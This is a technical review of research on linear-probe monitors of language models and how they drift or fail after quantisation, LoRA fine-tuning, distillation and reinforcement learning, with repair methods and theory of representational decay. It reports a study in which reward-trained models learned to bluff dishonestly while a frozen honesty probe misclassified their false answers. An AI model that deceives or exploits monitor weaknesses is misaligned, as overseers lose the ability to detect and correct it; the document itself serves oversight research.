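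Duan ran 2,520 of the 2,880 planned combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe, because three quantised versions were available only for Qwen. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as an AUC loss of at least 0.05 and a failure as an AUC below 0.70.

| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation (INT8, NF4) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
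| Quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast between quantisation and fine-tuning does not depend on the exact cutoff for a large drop. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantised combinations had such a drop, compared with more than 35% in each fine-tuned group.

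The 1,680 fine-tuned combinations provide less evidence than 1,680 independent tests would, because they come from only eight adapters, four per model. Merging an adapter barely changes what the model computes, so the merged results almost duplicate the unmerged ones. Probes for the same layer also share most of their training data. Duan trained the refusal adapter with three different seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024. The damage therefore did not come from one unlucky run, but its size is uncertain.

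The property being monitored mattered as much as the kind of update. Over all twelve updates, 57% of privacy probes had large drops, compared with 36% of harmfulness probes, 21% of high-stakes probes and 8% of refusal probes. These rates include the quantised models, which had only 16 large drops in total, so the rate for fine-tuned models alone must be between 82% and 86% for privacy and between 8% and 12% for refusal. Privacy probes account for 179 of the 231 failures.

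Part of this difference arises because an AUC near 1 changes little as class separation (d′) falls. The refusal monitor started with a median AUC of 0.993 and, by the formula AUC = Φ(d′/√2), would have to lose about 35% of its class separation to show a large drop. The privacy monitor started at 0.848 and would have to lose only 19%. But the median changes correspond to losses of roughly 8% for refusal and 32% for privacy, so the privacy signal did move further from its probe.

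Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, close to the surface of the text, and may occupy directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Two of the seven fine-tuning conditions also trained the models directly on text containing personal information. That fits the gradient formula above, but the refusal monitor fits it less well, since the monitor stayed comparatively stable even when the adapter was trained on refusals.

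A small drop in AUC can accompany a larger loss of recall when a monitor must avoid false alarms. The high-stakes probes lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Probes that read the model's responses may also be more fragile than those that read prompts. In a comparison of 12 combinations, the response probes lost 0.082 in AUC and the prompt probes lost 0.030.

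Some of these failures were predictable. Duan trained a predictor on information available before the update takes effect, such as the layer, the kind of update and the probe's original AUC. When it ranked losses under a kind of update it had never seen, its average rank correlation with the actual losses was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best lookup table of past averages. For an unseen model the advantage was much smaller, 0.67 against 0.64, but the predictor had little to learn from with only two models.

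### Repairing a probe without labels

Fresh probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC in the 42 combinations that Duan retrained. Because this is a median, the signal could still have been erased in a few combinations, but a larger test of realignment also suggests that fine-tuning moves signals rather than erasing them. Realignment maps the new model's activations back to the old model's coordinates, where the frozen probe can read them.

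To fit the map, Duan ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts. Call the old and new activations for prompt i hᵢ and hᵢ′. Duan does not specify the fitting rule, but the standard choice is least squares, which finds the matrix M that minimises

Σ ‖Mhᵢ′ − hᵢ‖²

The frozen probe then scores a new activation h′ as

w·(Mh′) + b = (Mᵀw)·h′ + b

The realigned monitor is therefore an ordinary linear probe on the new model, with weights Mᵀw. If it works, the property is still linearly decodable in the new model, so the original probe failed because of drift.

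With least squares, Mᵀw is also exactly what we would get by training a linear regression to predict the old probe's scores from the new activations. The old probe effectively supplies the labels, which saves human labelling, but its mistakes carry over, and the operator needs the old model or its stored activations. Relying on the old scores also limits realignment for properties that depend on behaviour. If a probe predicts whether a model will comply with a request, its old scores describe the old model and may be wrong about the new one, even when the map fits perfectly.

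Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations. Of these, 105 needed no repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The criterion was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring it above 0.70, but recovery was usually much better. With the best label-free map, privacy probes reached an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951.

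Duan ran two controls to test whether the map has to capture how each prompt's activation moved. The first replaced the fitted map with a random orthogonal matrix, which rotates or reflects all activations, to test whether the particular coordinates matter. The second paired each new activation with the old activation of a different prompt before fitting. This keeps the overall mean and spread of both sets but destroys the match between them, so it tests whether matching those statistics is enough. The probes did much worse under both controls than with no repair. Duan also fitted and tested the map on separate prompts, so it was not memorising its examples.

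### Why quantisation usually leaves probes alone

Quantisation rounds the weights, so a layer computes (W + E)x instead of Wx, where E holds the small rounding errors. No training follows, so the later layers keep their old weights apart from rounding. Like the frozen probe, they work properly only if the activations stay close to the old ones. A rotation that disabled the probe would usually damage the model's outputs too, because no training would adjust the later layers to it.

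Duan gives a similar explanation. Developers design quantisation methods to preserve a model's outputs, which tends to keep its activations in place, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. The QLoRA results fit this account. Quantisation to the four-bit NF4 format did little harm by itself, but training an adapter on top of it produced the highest rate of large drops in the study.

Quantisation can sometimes weaken probes, however. Bakker and Louizos repeated part of Duan's test with probes trained on XSTest. In Qwen2.5-7B, quantisation changed the probes' average AUC by less than 0.005. In the smaller Qwen2.5-3B, NF4 lowered it by 0.036 and INT8 by 0.023, mostly because of one of the six monitored layers. If that layer accounted for the whole NF4 loss, its own AUC would have fallen by about 0.22. A monitor at that layer would then have failed seriously after an update that is normally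 safe.

### Large rotations with little loss of accuracy

Tsatsos found much less damage from much heavier training. Tsatsos applied the XSTest probes from the four base models, which have 7 to 32 billion parameters, unchanged to two successors of each. One was the developer's own chat model, and the other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples produced with its larger model R1.

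The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. But the old probe's AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and −0.015 to +0.053 on a second set of prompts. Models with larger rotations did not lose more accuracy.

Distillation also rotated directions unrelated to safety by similar amounts. Tsatsos constructed 38 of these control directions in the same way as the safety direction, using labels such as whether a prompt was longer than average or began with "How". We would expect this result if training moved the coordinates generally, with no particular effect on harmfulness.

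If the activations scatter equally in every direction, as in the earlier two-dimensional example, a frozen probe should keep a fraction cos θ of the class separation that a fresh probe could achieve. For the distilled models this predicts 0.82 to 0.86, but the frozen probes kept 0.98, 0.88, 0.92 and 0.95.

Tsatsos suggests that part of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the cosine formula already assumes that the new component of the difference between the classes has no effect on the frozen probe's output. A fresh probe must also gain little from that component, which would happen if the activations vary widely along the new direction.

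In the same example, the class means are 2 apart and the scatter is 0.5. After a turn of 30 degrees, the means differ by 1.73 along the first coordinate and by 1 along the second. The frozen probe uses only the first coordinate, so its d′ is 1.73/0.5 = 3.46. If the scatter along the second coordinate is also 0.5, the best fresh probe has a d′ of 4, and the frozen probe's d′ is 87% of that. If the scatter there is 1.5, the best fresh probe has a d′ of only 3.53, and the frozen probe's d′ is 98% of that. If the scatter there is below 0.5, the share falls below 87%.

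The evidence that real probes do better than the cosine formula predicts is still weak. The average excess across the four distilled models is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but it comes from four values, only one of which is clearly above zero on its own. In the chat models, two probes kept more than the formula predicts and two kept less.

The old probe seems to have transferred less completely than the change in AUC suggests, for two reasons. First, the successors separated safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models did, which hid some of the probe's loss. Its AUC on XSTest was 0.006 to 0.033 lower than that of a fresh probe on the same successor. Second, its scores shifted relative to the threshold. The false-positive rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous was 29% to 42% in the base models and 38% to 68% in the distilled successors.

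### Conflicting results on the same prompts

Tsatsos and Duan disagree less than their headline results suggest. Duan's refusal monitor also used XSTest, and its median AUC loss of 0.005 is within the range that Tsatsos measured. Most of Duan's large drops involved privacy, harmfulness or high-stakes situations, which Tsatsos did not test in this way. A probe's survival on XSTest therefore isn't evidence that probes for other properties will survive.

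Bakker and Louizos found that XSTest probes aren't always stable either. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on 256 or 512 refusal examples, using LoRA or QLoRA. Averaged over six layers, the AUC of standard probes fell by 0.080 to 0.098 in the smaller model and 0.048 to 0.081 in the larger one. Duan used the same 7B model, layers and test prompts, and also trained a refusal adapter. The difference in results may come from the training data or settings, but neither study isolates the cause. A few hundred examples degraded the probes more here than 800,000 reasoning samples did in Tsatsos's models, so the amount of training doesn't reliably predict drift.

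Bakker and Louizos also tested a probe that depends less on a model's own coordinates. They describe each activation u by its angle to a fixed set of reference examples, or anchors, and train the probe on these angles:

angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖))

where v is the activation of an anchor. In the version that worked best, u and v combine the activations of all six monitored layers. After the same refusal fine-tuning, this probe's AUC fell by only 0.033 to 0.042 in the 3B model and 0.001 to 0.012 in the 7B model.

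A rotation shared by every activation would not explain the results above, because they used anchor activations from the original model. Such a rotation preserves the angles between activations and anchors only if the updated model computes the anchors too. When Bakker and Louizos recomputed the anchors after the update, the six-layer probe did about as well in some cases and worse in others. Anchored probes that read a single layer lost more than standard probes in most tests on the 7B model. So the benefit may come mainly from combining layers, which limits the harm when the representation changes at one of them. The results also suggest that fine-tuning does more than rotate the whole representation at once.

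### Reinforcement learning with no monitor in the reward

In a preliminary run, Tsatsos also applied probes to versions of the base models that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning alone. The activations before and after training had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 on XSTest prompts, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The probes' AUC changed by at most 0.002.

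Tsatsos left these checkpoints out of the main study because they had hardly changed, so they couldn't be used to test whether a probe survives change. They are even weaker evidence about long reinforcement-learning runs at frontier laboratories, which may train on many more tasks and change the model far more. The result shows only that some reinforcement learning barely changes activations on these prompts.

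A longer public run had a clearer effect. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) examined checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B during reinforcement learning on coding tasks, up to step 2,400. Each test prompt assigns a task to each of several named entities, adds distracting text, and then asks for one entity's task. A linear probe predicts the right answer from the last token's activation.

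The accuracy of a probe frozen on the base model fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while that of probes refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. Refitting therefore recovered about half of the loss. The other half could be partial erasure, at least for this kind of probe and location. The model also got worse at these questions, and its accuracy on prompts with ten entities fell from 0.59 to 0.51. However, another measurement on the same run showed no clear trend in the refitted probes. The evidence that the signal moved is therefore stronger than the evidence that it was partly erased, and both come from one run and concern a property with no direct connection to safety.

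In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied a case in which reinforcement learning made a model dishonest. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on logic puzzles that give some facts and rules and ask whether a goal follows from them. The model always got some reward for answering "derivable", even without a valid proof. It got reward for answering "underivable" only if it also listed every fact that does follow, with a correct justification for each. When the honest answer brought too little reward on average, the model learned to bluff and call almost every goal derivable.

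Before this training, Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a linear probe that distinguished derivable from underivable puzzles, and they never used it in the reward. In the ten models that collapsed into bluffing, the frozen probe still had an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99. But its scores for underivable puzzles had risen, and at the original threshold it classified 55% to 98% of them as derivable, in line with the models' false answers. In the runs that ended honest, including some that had bluffed for a while and recovered, the probe was still 91% to 99.6% accurate at the original threshold.

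The gradient formula may explain why the scores moved this way. Training made the answer "derivable" more likely on underivable puzzles. If moving an activation along w also makes that answer more likely, then (Vw)·δ is not zero, and the same updates raise the probe's score. A probe fitted to the truth may also have picked up signs of the answer the model was about to give, because that answer was usually correct before training.

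This is drift, because no part of the reward depended on the probe. But as in obfuscation, the activations moved along the probe's direction, w, so the monitor could not detect the truth while the model answered falsely. Movement along w is therefore weaker evidence of detector pressure when the probe measures a property directly relevant to the rewarded behaviour. The probe failed in the runs that became dishonest but not in the honest ones, so an operator who checked it only on well-behaved models would have missed the failure.

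These were small models trained on a synthetic task for at most 200 steps. A new threshold would have restored most of the probe's lost accuracy. If the scores in the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold gives an accuracy of about 84% at an AUC of 0.92 and 95% at an AUC of 0.99. To find that threshold, the operator would need puzzles with known answers, because the model's own answers no longer indicated the truth.

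## How unused representations decay through random weight changes

The fine-tuning runs described so far mostly moved signals without erasing them. Luo and colleagues studied much longer runs, on data that lacked some of the patterns a network had learned in pretraining. The network soon stopped producing the missing patterns, but its representation of them survived for orders of magnitude more training steps before it decayed. Nothing in the training objective rewarded this decay, so it is a form of incidental loss. Luo and colleagues attribute it to random weight changes, which build up because the training loss doesn't correct them.

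### A grammar with rules to delete

Luo and colleagues trained small transformers on text from an artificial grammar, so they knew exactly which patterns each network had seen. The grammar builds a text from the top down, replacing each symbol with a pair of symbols from the level below until only tokens remain. Each symbol has several replacement rules, and one is chosen at random.

In a miniature version, the top symbol becomes either A B or B A. A becomes the token pair p q or r s, and B becomes p s or r q. The text "r s p s" therefore comes from A B. Each pair comes from only one symbol, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the tokens to the symbols. During pretraining, the network comes to represent p q and r s similarly, because both are ways of writing A.

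Suppose that fine-tuning uses only texts in which A is p q and B is p s, which deletes the rules that produce r s and r q. Even if the network stops writing r s, it may still represent r s as A when it reads it.

The real grammar had 24 symbols at each level and four levels of rules, which gives texts of 16 tokens. In the main experiment, each symbol had six rules, and fine-tuning kept three of them. The network had 12.6 million weights. Pretraining lasted a million steps and fine-tuning up to ten million, at a learning rate of 0.0001 and without weight decay.

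To measure behaviour, Luo and colleagues sampled texts from the network, worked out which rules each text used and calculated what share of those rules had been deleted. This share starts at one half, as in the pretraining data. To measure representation, they took texts written with kept rules and rewrote one symbol using a deleted rule. If the network still represents the symbol, its activations for the two versions should be similar.

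They also trained a linear probe at each checkpoint to predict a symbol from the activations. The training texts used only kept rules, and in the test texts a deleted rule had produced the symbol. They took the best result from any layer. This test is harder than those in earlier sections because the probe can succeed only if the network represents r s in the same way as p q. A probe trained on examples of r s might still work where this one fails, so a failure here does not prove that the representation of r s has been erased.

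### Fast suppression and slow loss

The network stopped generating deleted rules early in fine-tuning, first at the lowest level of the grammar and then at higher ones. The time this took was roughly proportional to k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level, counted up from the tokens. With three rules kept, suppression took about five times as long at the fourth level as at the first. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which pushes the network's predictions less strongly at higher levels because deleting rules there changes the statistical link between a token and its context less. Their calculation matches the results at every level, but its assumptions hold only for the lowest.

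The representation and the network's use of it barely changed during this period and declined only much later. Luo and colleagues gave the network the first half of a text that could contain deleted rules and let it write the second half. After suppression, it wrote almost entirely with kept rules, and its second half usually fitted the first. This required it to identify the top symbol of the first half, even when deleted rules had produced it. Much later in fine-tuning, many more second halves failed to fit, but almost only when the first half contained deleted rules. The network could no longer use these patterns either, so the probe's training was not the only reason it failed.

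They also resumed training on the full grammar from different checkpoints. When training resumed after the rules were suppressed but before the representation was lost, the network relearned deleted rules at the three upper levels faster than an untrained network learned them. By the end of fine-tuning, only the top level still had this advantage. This was a single run. Relearning also began to slow while the probe was still accurate, because fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable. Relearning time therefore depends on how strongly the rules are suppressed as well as on the state of the representation.

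### Steady pushes and random steps

The networks were trained with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its recent gradients. Each step therefore moves a weight by roughly the learning rate η, whether the gradient is large or small. How far the weight moves over many steps depends on whether its updates keep the same sign.

If the gradient always points the same way, t steps move the weight by

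D ≈ ηt

If the signs are random, the steps partly cancel. Write each step as ηξᵢ, where ξᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. When we square the total displacement, the products of different steps average to zero, which leaves t terms of η². The typical displacement is therefore

D ≈ η√t

A weight takes D/η steps to move a distance D under a steady gradient and (D/η)² steps under noise, where η is the learning rate. At η = 0.0001, moving by 0.01 takes 100 steps under a steady gradient and 10,000 under noise. Cutting the learning rate to a third makes the steady change take three times as long (300 steps) and the random change nine times as long (90,000 steps).

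Luo and colleagues tested this prediction with learning rates (η) of 0.0003, 0.0001 and 0.00003. The suppression curves coincided when the researchers multiplied time by η, while the representation curves coincided when they multiplied it by η². Late in training, the weights' overall distance from their pretrained values also grew roughly as √t, as it would in a random walk.

Noise randomly changes all the weights. When a change harms the kept rules, the loss rises and the gradient tends to reverse the change. Changes that harm only the representation of deleted rules don't affect the loss, so they accumulate.

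Another possible explanation is that the representation decays because training keeps pushing down the probability of deleted rules. To test this, Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token once it was about 3,000 times less likely than the most likely one. Once the deleted rules were suppressed, this removed the average gradient against them but left the random variation between batches. The share of deleted rules then levelled off at a small value, but the representation decayed along the same curve as before.

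### What theory predicts about noise

Theorists often treat the many weight settings with the same minimal loss as a connected surface. The gradient keeps the network close to this surface, but noise can move the network along it. According to *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (Li, Wen and Lyu, 2025), Adam takes about 1/η steps to reach the surface and then moves along it over about 1/η² steps. The grammar experiment had the same two timescales.

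However, noise can produce a steady drift along the surface as well as a random walk. The drift is towards flatter regions, where small weight changes raise the loss less. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent, *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes a drift whose speed is proportional to η². At that speed, a given distance also takes time proportional to 1/η², so the learning-rate test alone cannot distinguish steady drift from a random walk. The growth of the weight distance as √t favours a random walk, because a steady drift would make it grow in proportion to t, but a small steady component could still cause some of the damage.

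The 1/η² rule also doesn't hold for every network and optimiser. In Pashakhanloo (2025), *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, the rate of random spreading is proportional to η² if noise pushes the weights directly along the surface. If noise doesn't push the weights along the surface while they are on it, it must first move them off, and the rate is proportional to η³. Cutting the learning rate to a third would then slow the spreading 27-fold.

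Larger batches average out some noise, but under Adam they may not reduce the total random movement. In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derived a rule that raises the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size. If developers follow it, quadrupling the batch size doubles the learning rate η and quarters the number of steps t for the same data, so η²t, which sets the size of the random displacement, stays the same.

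Noise can also move a signal that the task still uses, without erasing it. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) analysed a linear network that learns to reproduce its input. Noise slowly rotated the hidden activations while the output weights compensated, and the rotation was slower for frequently presented inputs. Once a task stops using a signal, the loss no longer keeps it readable.

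### Weight decay and a pull toward the old weights

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment with two additions to training. One was ordinary weight decay. The other used the same rule to pull weights toward their pretrained values, θ₀, instead of toward zero:

θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

Acting alone, either rule closes about 63% of the distance to its target in 1/(ηλ) steps, which is 100,000 steps at η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1. Neither rule changed how quickly the network stopped generating deleted rules, because suppression needed only a small change in the weights and finished long before then.

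Weight decay, which can also help one internal mechanism replace another, made the representation degrade sooner. With learning rate η and weight decay coefficient λ, the probe's accuracy fell after about 1/(ηλ) steps if that was shorter than the time noise alone would take. If it was longer, noise did most of the damage first, so weight decay made little difference.

The pull toward the old weights limited how far noise could carry them. A short calculation shows why. Let x be a weight's displacement from its pretrained value. At each step, noise adds about η² to the average of x², while the pull removes about 2ηλ times that average. The two balance when

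average x² = η/(2λ)

With the values above, the typical displacement levels off at about 0.022. Without the pull, a random walk would reach this distance in 50,000 steps and keep going. With a larger λ, the walk levels off at a smaller displacement. In the experiments, a strong pull kept the probe's accuracy close to 100% for the whole run, while the weakest pull only delayed the drop in accuracy.

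Holding weights or representations in place can make a network harder to train on new tasks. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) describes image classifiers and recurrent networks that learned one task after another. Strongly anchoring the weights almost froze the representations, and anchoring an old representation directly made later tasks harder to learn.

Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, arrived at the same 1/(ηλ) timescale by a different route. They studied image classifiers whose training data no longer included some of the original classes. Late in training, weight updates affect only the directions that separate the current classes. What remains of an old class lies outside these directions, where weight decay acts but the gradient doesn't. If μ is the average activation of the old class, then

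μ(t) = (1 − ηλ)^(t − t₀) μ(t₀)

where t₀ is the step at which this late phase begins. After 1/(ηλ) further steps, about 37% of μ remains.

In their analysis, weight decay also protects old classes in one respect, by limiting the growth of activations in the directions the current classes use. That growth would add scatter and make the old classes harder to separate. Their theory predicts that μ stays constant without weight decay, so it doesn't account for the slow random loss that Luo and colleagues measured with λ set to zero.

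### Evidence from language models

To test natural language, Luo and colleagues pretrained a transformer with 34 million weights on documents that switched at random between English and French sentences, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model's French output fell rapidly, well before step 100, but its representation of French changed only after about step 100. They measured the representation by comparing activations for a French sentence with those for the same sentence with most of its words shuffled. The two sets of activations became more similar as fine-tuning continued, which suggests that the model was losing its representation of what the sentence meant.

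French text also became less useful to the model as context. Before the representation changed, a coherent French passage helped the model predict the next English sentence about as much as an English passage did. By the end of fine-tuning, it barely helped.

Relearning slowed at about the same time. When Luo and colleagues resumed bilingual training from step 100, the model recovered its French almost immediately. When they resumed from step 1,000 or later, it needed much more training, nearly as much as a model trained only on English. Experiments with English and Turkish, which share less structure, gave similar results.

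The gap between suppression and loss was much smaller in the bilingual model than in the grammar experiment. Relearning French was considerably slower after only 1,000 steps of English, or about 33 million tokens at about 33,000 per step. Weight decay was probably not the cause, because its timescale, 1/(ηλ), was about 170,000 steps, and the representation changed in a similar way without it. But the evidence that random noise causes the loss comes from the grammar experiment. In the bilingual model, the average gradient may still have been adapting shared weights to English at step 1,000, which could have damaged French directly.

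The evidence from larger models is weaker still. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Qwen2.5-Coder, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python code rewritten to use a single style of indentation or string formatting. They found that behaviour and representation separated in a similar way over 30,000 steps only in limited cases.

Other work supports the early stage, in which a model keeps a capability it has stopped showing. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), fine-tuning almost eliminated a model's ability to write stories with a twist. At a low learning rate, it removed no meaningful amount of the relevant information from the activations, and at a higher rate it removed somewhat more. Further fine-tuning easily restored the ability. A LessWrong post, *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning*, attributes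 such recoveries to structure that remains in the weights, since reconnecting it to the output is easier than learning the capability again.

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* that many drops in performance reflect a loss of "task alignment" rather than of knowledge. The early training steps on a new task disrupt the model's ability to apply what it knows to the old one.

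However, slow loss need not come from noise. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught transformers invented facts and then trained them only on new facts. When the new answers all came from one part of the vocabulary, recall of old facts with answers elsewhere in the vocabulary collapsed, partly recovered without further exposure to those facts, and then slowly declined. A shared shift in the activations caused the collapse. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the shift's effect on the model's output scores, recall stayed almost perfect apart from the slow decline.

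They attribute this erosion to interference between facts. Each new fact produces a gradient that also moves the activations of old facts with similar subjects, and these changes accumulate even in a theory without noise. The results may differ from those of the grammar experiment because Luo and colleagues removed familiar rules from the training data, while Palit and colleagues added new associations.

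Palit and colleagues also fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts. When the new facts were arbitrary, the model's recall of facts from pretraining fell and then recovered. When the subjects hinted at the answers, as a car model hints at its maker, recall kept declining. Even then, removing one direction from the change in each weight matrix restored recall of most of the old facts. A model can therefore retain most of its knowledge through a long decline in its answers.

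### When a safety-relevant signal could decay

A signal that represents something like deception can decay through accumulated noise only if nothing in continued training uses it. A model that has stopped deceiving people may still need to represent deception to follow the plot of a novel or refuse to help with a fraud, and training on such examples would correct random damage to the signal.

Occasional use may be enough to preserve a representation. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that mixing a small sample of old examples into later training kept the old classes linearly separable, although the classifier needed far more of them to keep labelling those classes correctly. Classifiers that started from pretrained weights lost almost no separability even with very few old examples. These were image models, but the result suggests that a safety-relevant property would have to be almost absent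 from later training before its representation decayed.

A more plausible danger is partial loss. In the grammar, the network still represented every symbol because the remaining rules used them. It lost only the link between those symbols and the deleted ways of writing them. A language model could likewise keep its representation of harm but stop connecting it to kinds of harmful request that its later training data left out, such as requests in a particular language. A probe would still perform well on the kinds of request that remained in the data but miss those left out.

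The learning rate and the length of training also matter. If the rate changes during a run, the typical random displacement is about √(Σηₜ²), where ηₜ is the rate at step t. Steps at a low rate add little to this sum. A run whose rate falls linearly to zero produces the same typical random displacement as a run one third as long that stays at the starting rate.

Luo and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so the effect of reinforcement learning on this slow loss is unknown. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning preserves earlier capabilities better than supervised fine-tuning because it tends to change the model's output distribution less. But in the grammar experiment, the outputs changed long before the representation decayed, so stable outputs would not guarantee that an unused signal survives. If the 1/η² rule also holds for reinforcement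 learning, noise would need 10,000 times as many steps to do the same damage at a learning rate of 0.000001 as at 0.0001, so the learning rate could matter more than the choice of method.

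## How compression removes detail the objective does not need

In the grammar experiment, unused representations decayed slowly because nothing in the objective drove the decay. An objective can remove information much faster if it rewards a network for treating different inputs alike. Researchers call this compression, but they use the word for three different changes in a network's activations. (Quantisation is something else again, since it compresses the stored weights.)

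In information theory, compression means that a layer's activations carry fewer bits about the input. In geometry, it can mean that the activations spread over fewer dimensions. A common measure of this is the effective rank, which starts from the share pᵢ of the total variance along each principal axis:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. Compression can also mean that examples with the same label move closer together, relative to the distance between labels. This threatens probes most directly, because probes are often used to detect a difference between inputs that the training objective treats as the same.

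### The information-bottleneck dispute

The best-known theory of compression in neural networks is the information bottleneck. For an input X and a label Y, it defines the ideal representation T as the one that minimises

I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets the value of information about the label. Such a representation drops whatever doesn't help to predict Y. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that networks approach this ideal in two phases. A layer first gains information about both the input and the label, then loses information about the input. They attributed the second phase to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent and thought it explained why networks generalise well.

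*On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* (Saxe, Bansal and colleagues, 2018) reproduced the two phases in the original network, whose units used tanh, a function that flattens out at −1 and 1. The second phase, compression, disappeared when the units used ReLU instead, a more common function with no upper limit. Tanh networks also compressed when each training step used the whole dataset, which leaves no randomness in the updates. Some networks generalised well without compressing, and others compressed but generalised poorly.

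Much of the disagreement came from how bits are measured. Because a trained network's activations are an exact function of its inputs, I(X;T) is generally infinite if the inputs vary continuously. If the inputs form a finite list, I(X;T) stays constant as long as different inputs produce different activations. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that this condition almost always holds in standard language models.

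Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted each activation into one of 30 equal bins between −1 and 1 so that the measured information could change. The top bin holds every activation above 0.933, which tanh produces from any value above 1.68. Suppose a unit multiplies a normally distributed input by a weight of 1. About 9% of its activations then land in the two outermost bins. If training raises the weight to 10, 87% do, and the measured information falls, although the exact activations still differ.

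*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) showed that the binned estimates had been tracking how tightly the network clusters inputs of the same class, so the apparent loss of information was a loss of variation within classes.

Even from a sound estimate of total information, we could infer little about any one probe. Saxe and colleagues trained a linear network with 100 inputs, of which only 30 affected the target. To get finite values, they calculated information as though the activations contained some noise. Information about the 70 irrelevant inputs rose at first and then fell, while the total kept rising, so a monitor that read one of those 70 inputs would have lost its signal.

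### Neural collapse, step by step

Variation within a class can disappear almost completely if training continues for long enough. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three types of image classifier on seven standard datasets, well beyond the point at which they labelled nearly every training image correctly. The loss can still fall after that point, because the network can become more confident. During this terminal phase, four things happened at the last layer before the output:

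1. The activations of each class converged on their average, the class mean.
2. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre, with equal angles between every pair. For C classes, the cosine of each angle approached −1/(C − 1), which is as far apart as C equally spaced directions can be.
3. The output weights for each class lined up with that class's mean.
4. The network's decision became equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

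The total covariance of the activations is the sum of the covariance between classes and the covariance within them, Σ_T = Σ_B + Σ_W. In the first step of neural collapse, which is the one that matters for probes, Σ_W approaches zero.

A short argument shows why an objective would favour this. For fixed output weights W, the usual classification loss is a convex function of the activation h. By Jensen's inequality, if we replace every activation in a class with the class mean μ, the average loss can't rise:

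L(Wμ) ≤ average of L(Whᵢ)

The replacement also shortens the activations on average, since ‖μ‖² equals the average of ‖hᵢ‖² minus the variance within the class. If anything in training discourages large activations, as weight decay does indirectly, then a network that can place its activations freely does best when it maps each class to a single point.

Suppose a classifier sorts customer messages into refund requests and everything else. Some of the refund requests are fraudulent, but the labels don't mark which. At the last layer, fraudulent requests centre on (1, 0.5) and honest ones on (1, −0.5), with a standard deviation of 0.25 in each direction. A probe on the second coordinate separates them with an AUC of 0.998. As the refund class collapses towards a single point, both groups move towards (1, 0).

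As in the earlier two-dimensional example, a newly trained probe could in principle still separate the groups if the gap and the scatter shrank by the same factor. In practice, some noise doesn't shrink, such as the rounding error when the monitor stores activations at low precision. With a fixed noise of 0.05, the probe's AUC falls from 0.997 to 0.90 when the class has shrunk tenfold and to 0.56 when it has shrunk a hundredfold, while a probe for the label itself would work better than before.

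Collapse on the training data may not extend to new inputs. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) confirmed the original finding for training images, but found that a standard network did not collapse in the same way on test images. A monitor works on new inputs, so it may still find variation that has vanished from the network's representations of the training data.

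### How far back the loss extends

Neural collapse describes the last layer, but in image classifiers the compression often begins much earlier. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe at every layer to predict the labels the network was trained on. In a 19-layer network trained on the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the probe at layer 7 reached 98% of the network's final accuracy. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, added little accuracy but reduced the number of dimensions with non-negligible variance to about ten, the number of classes.

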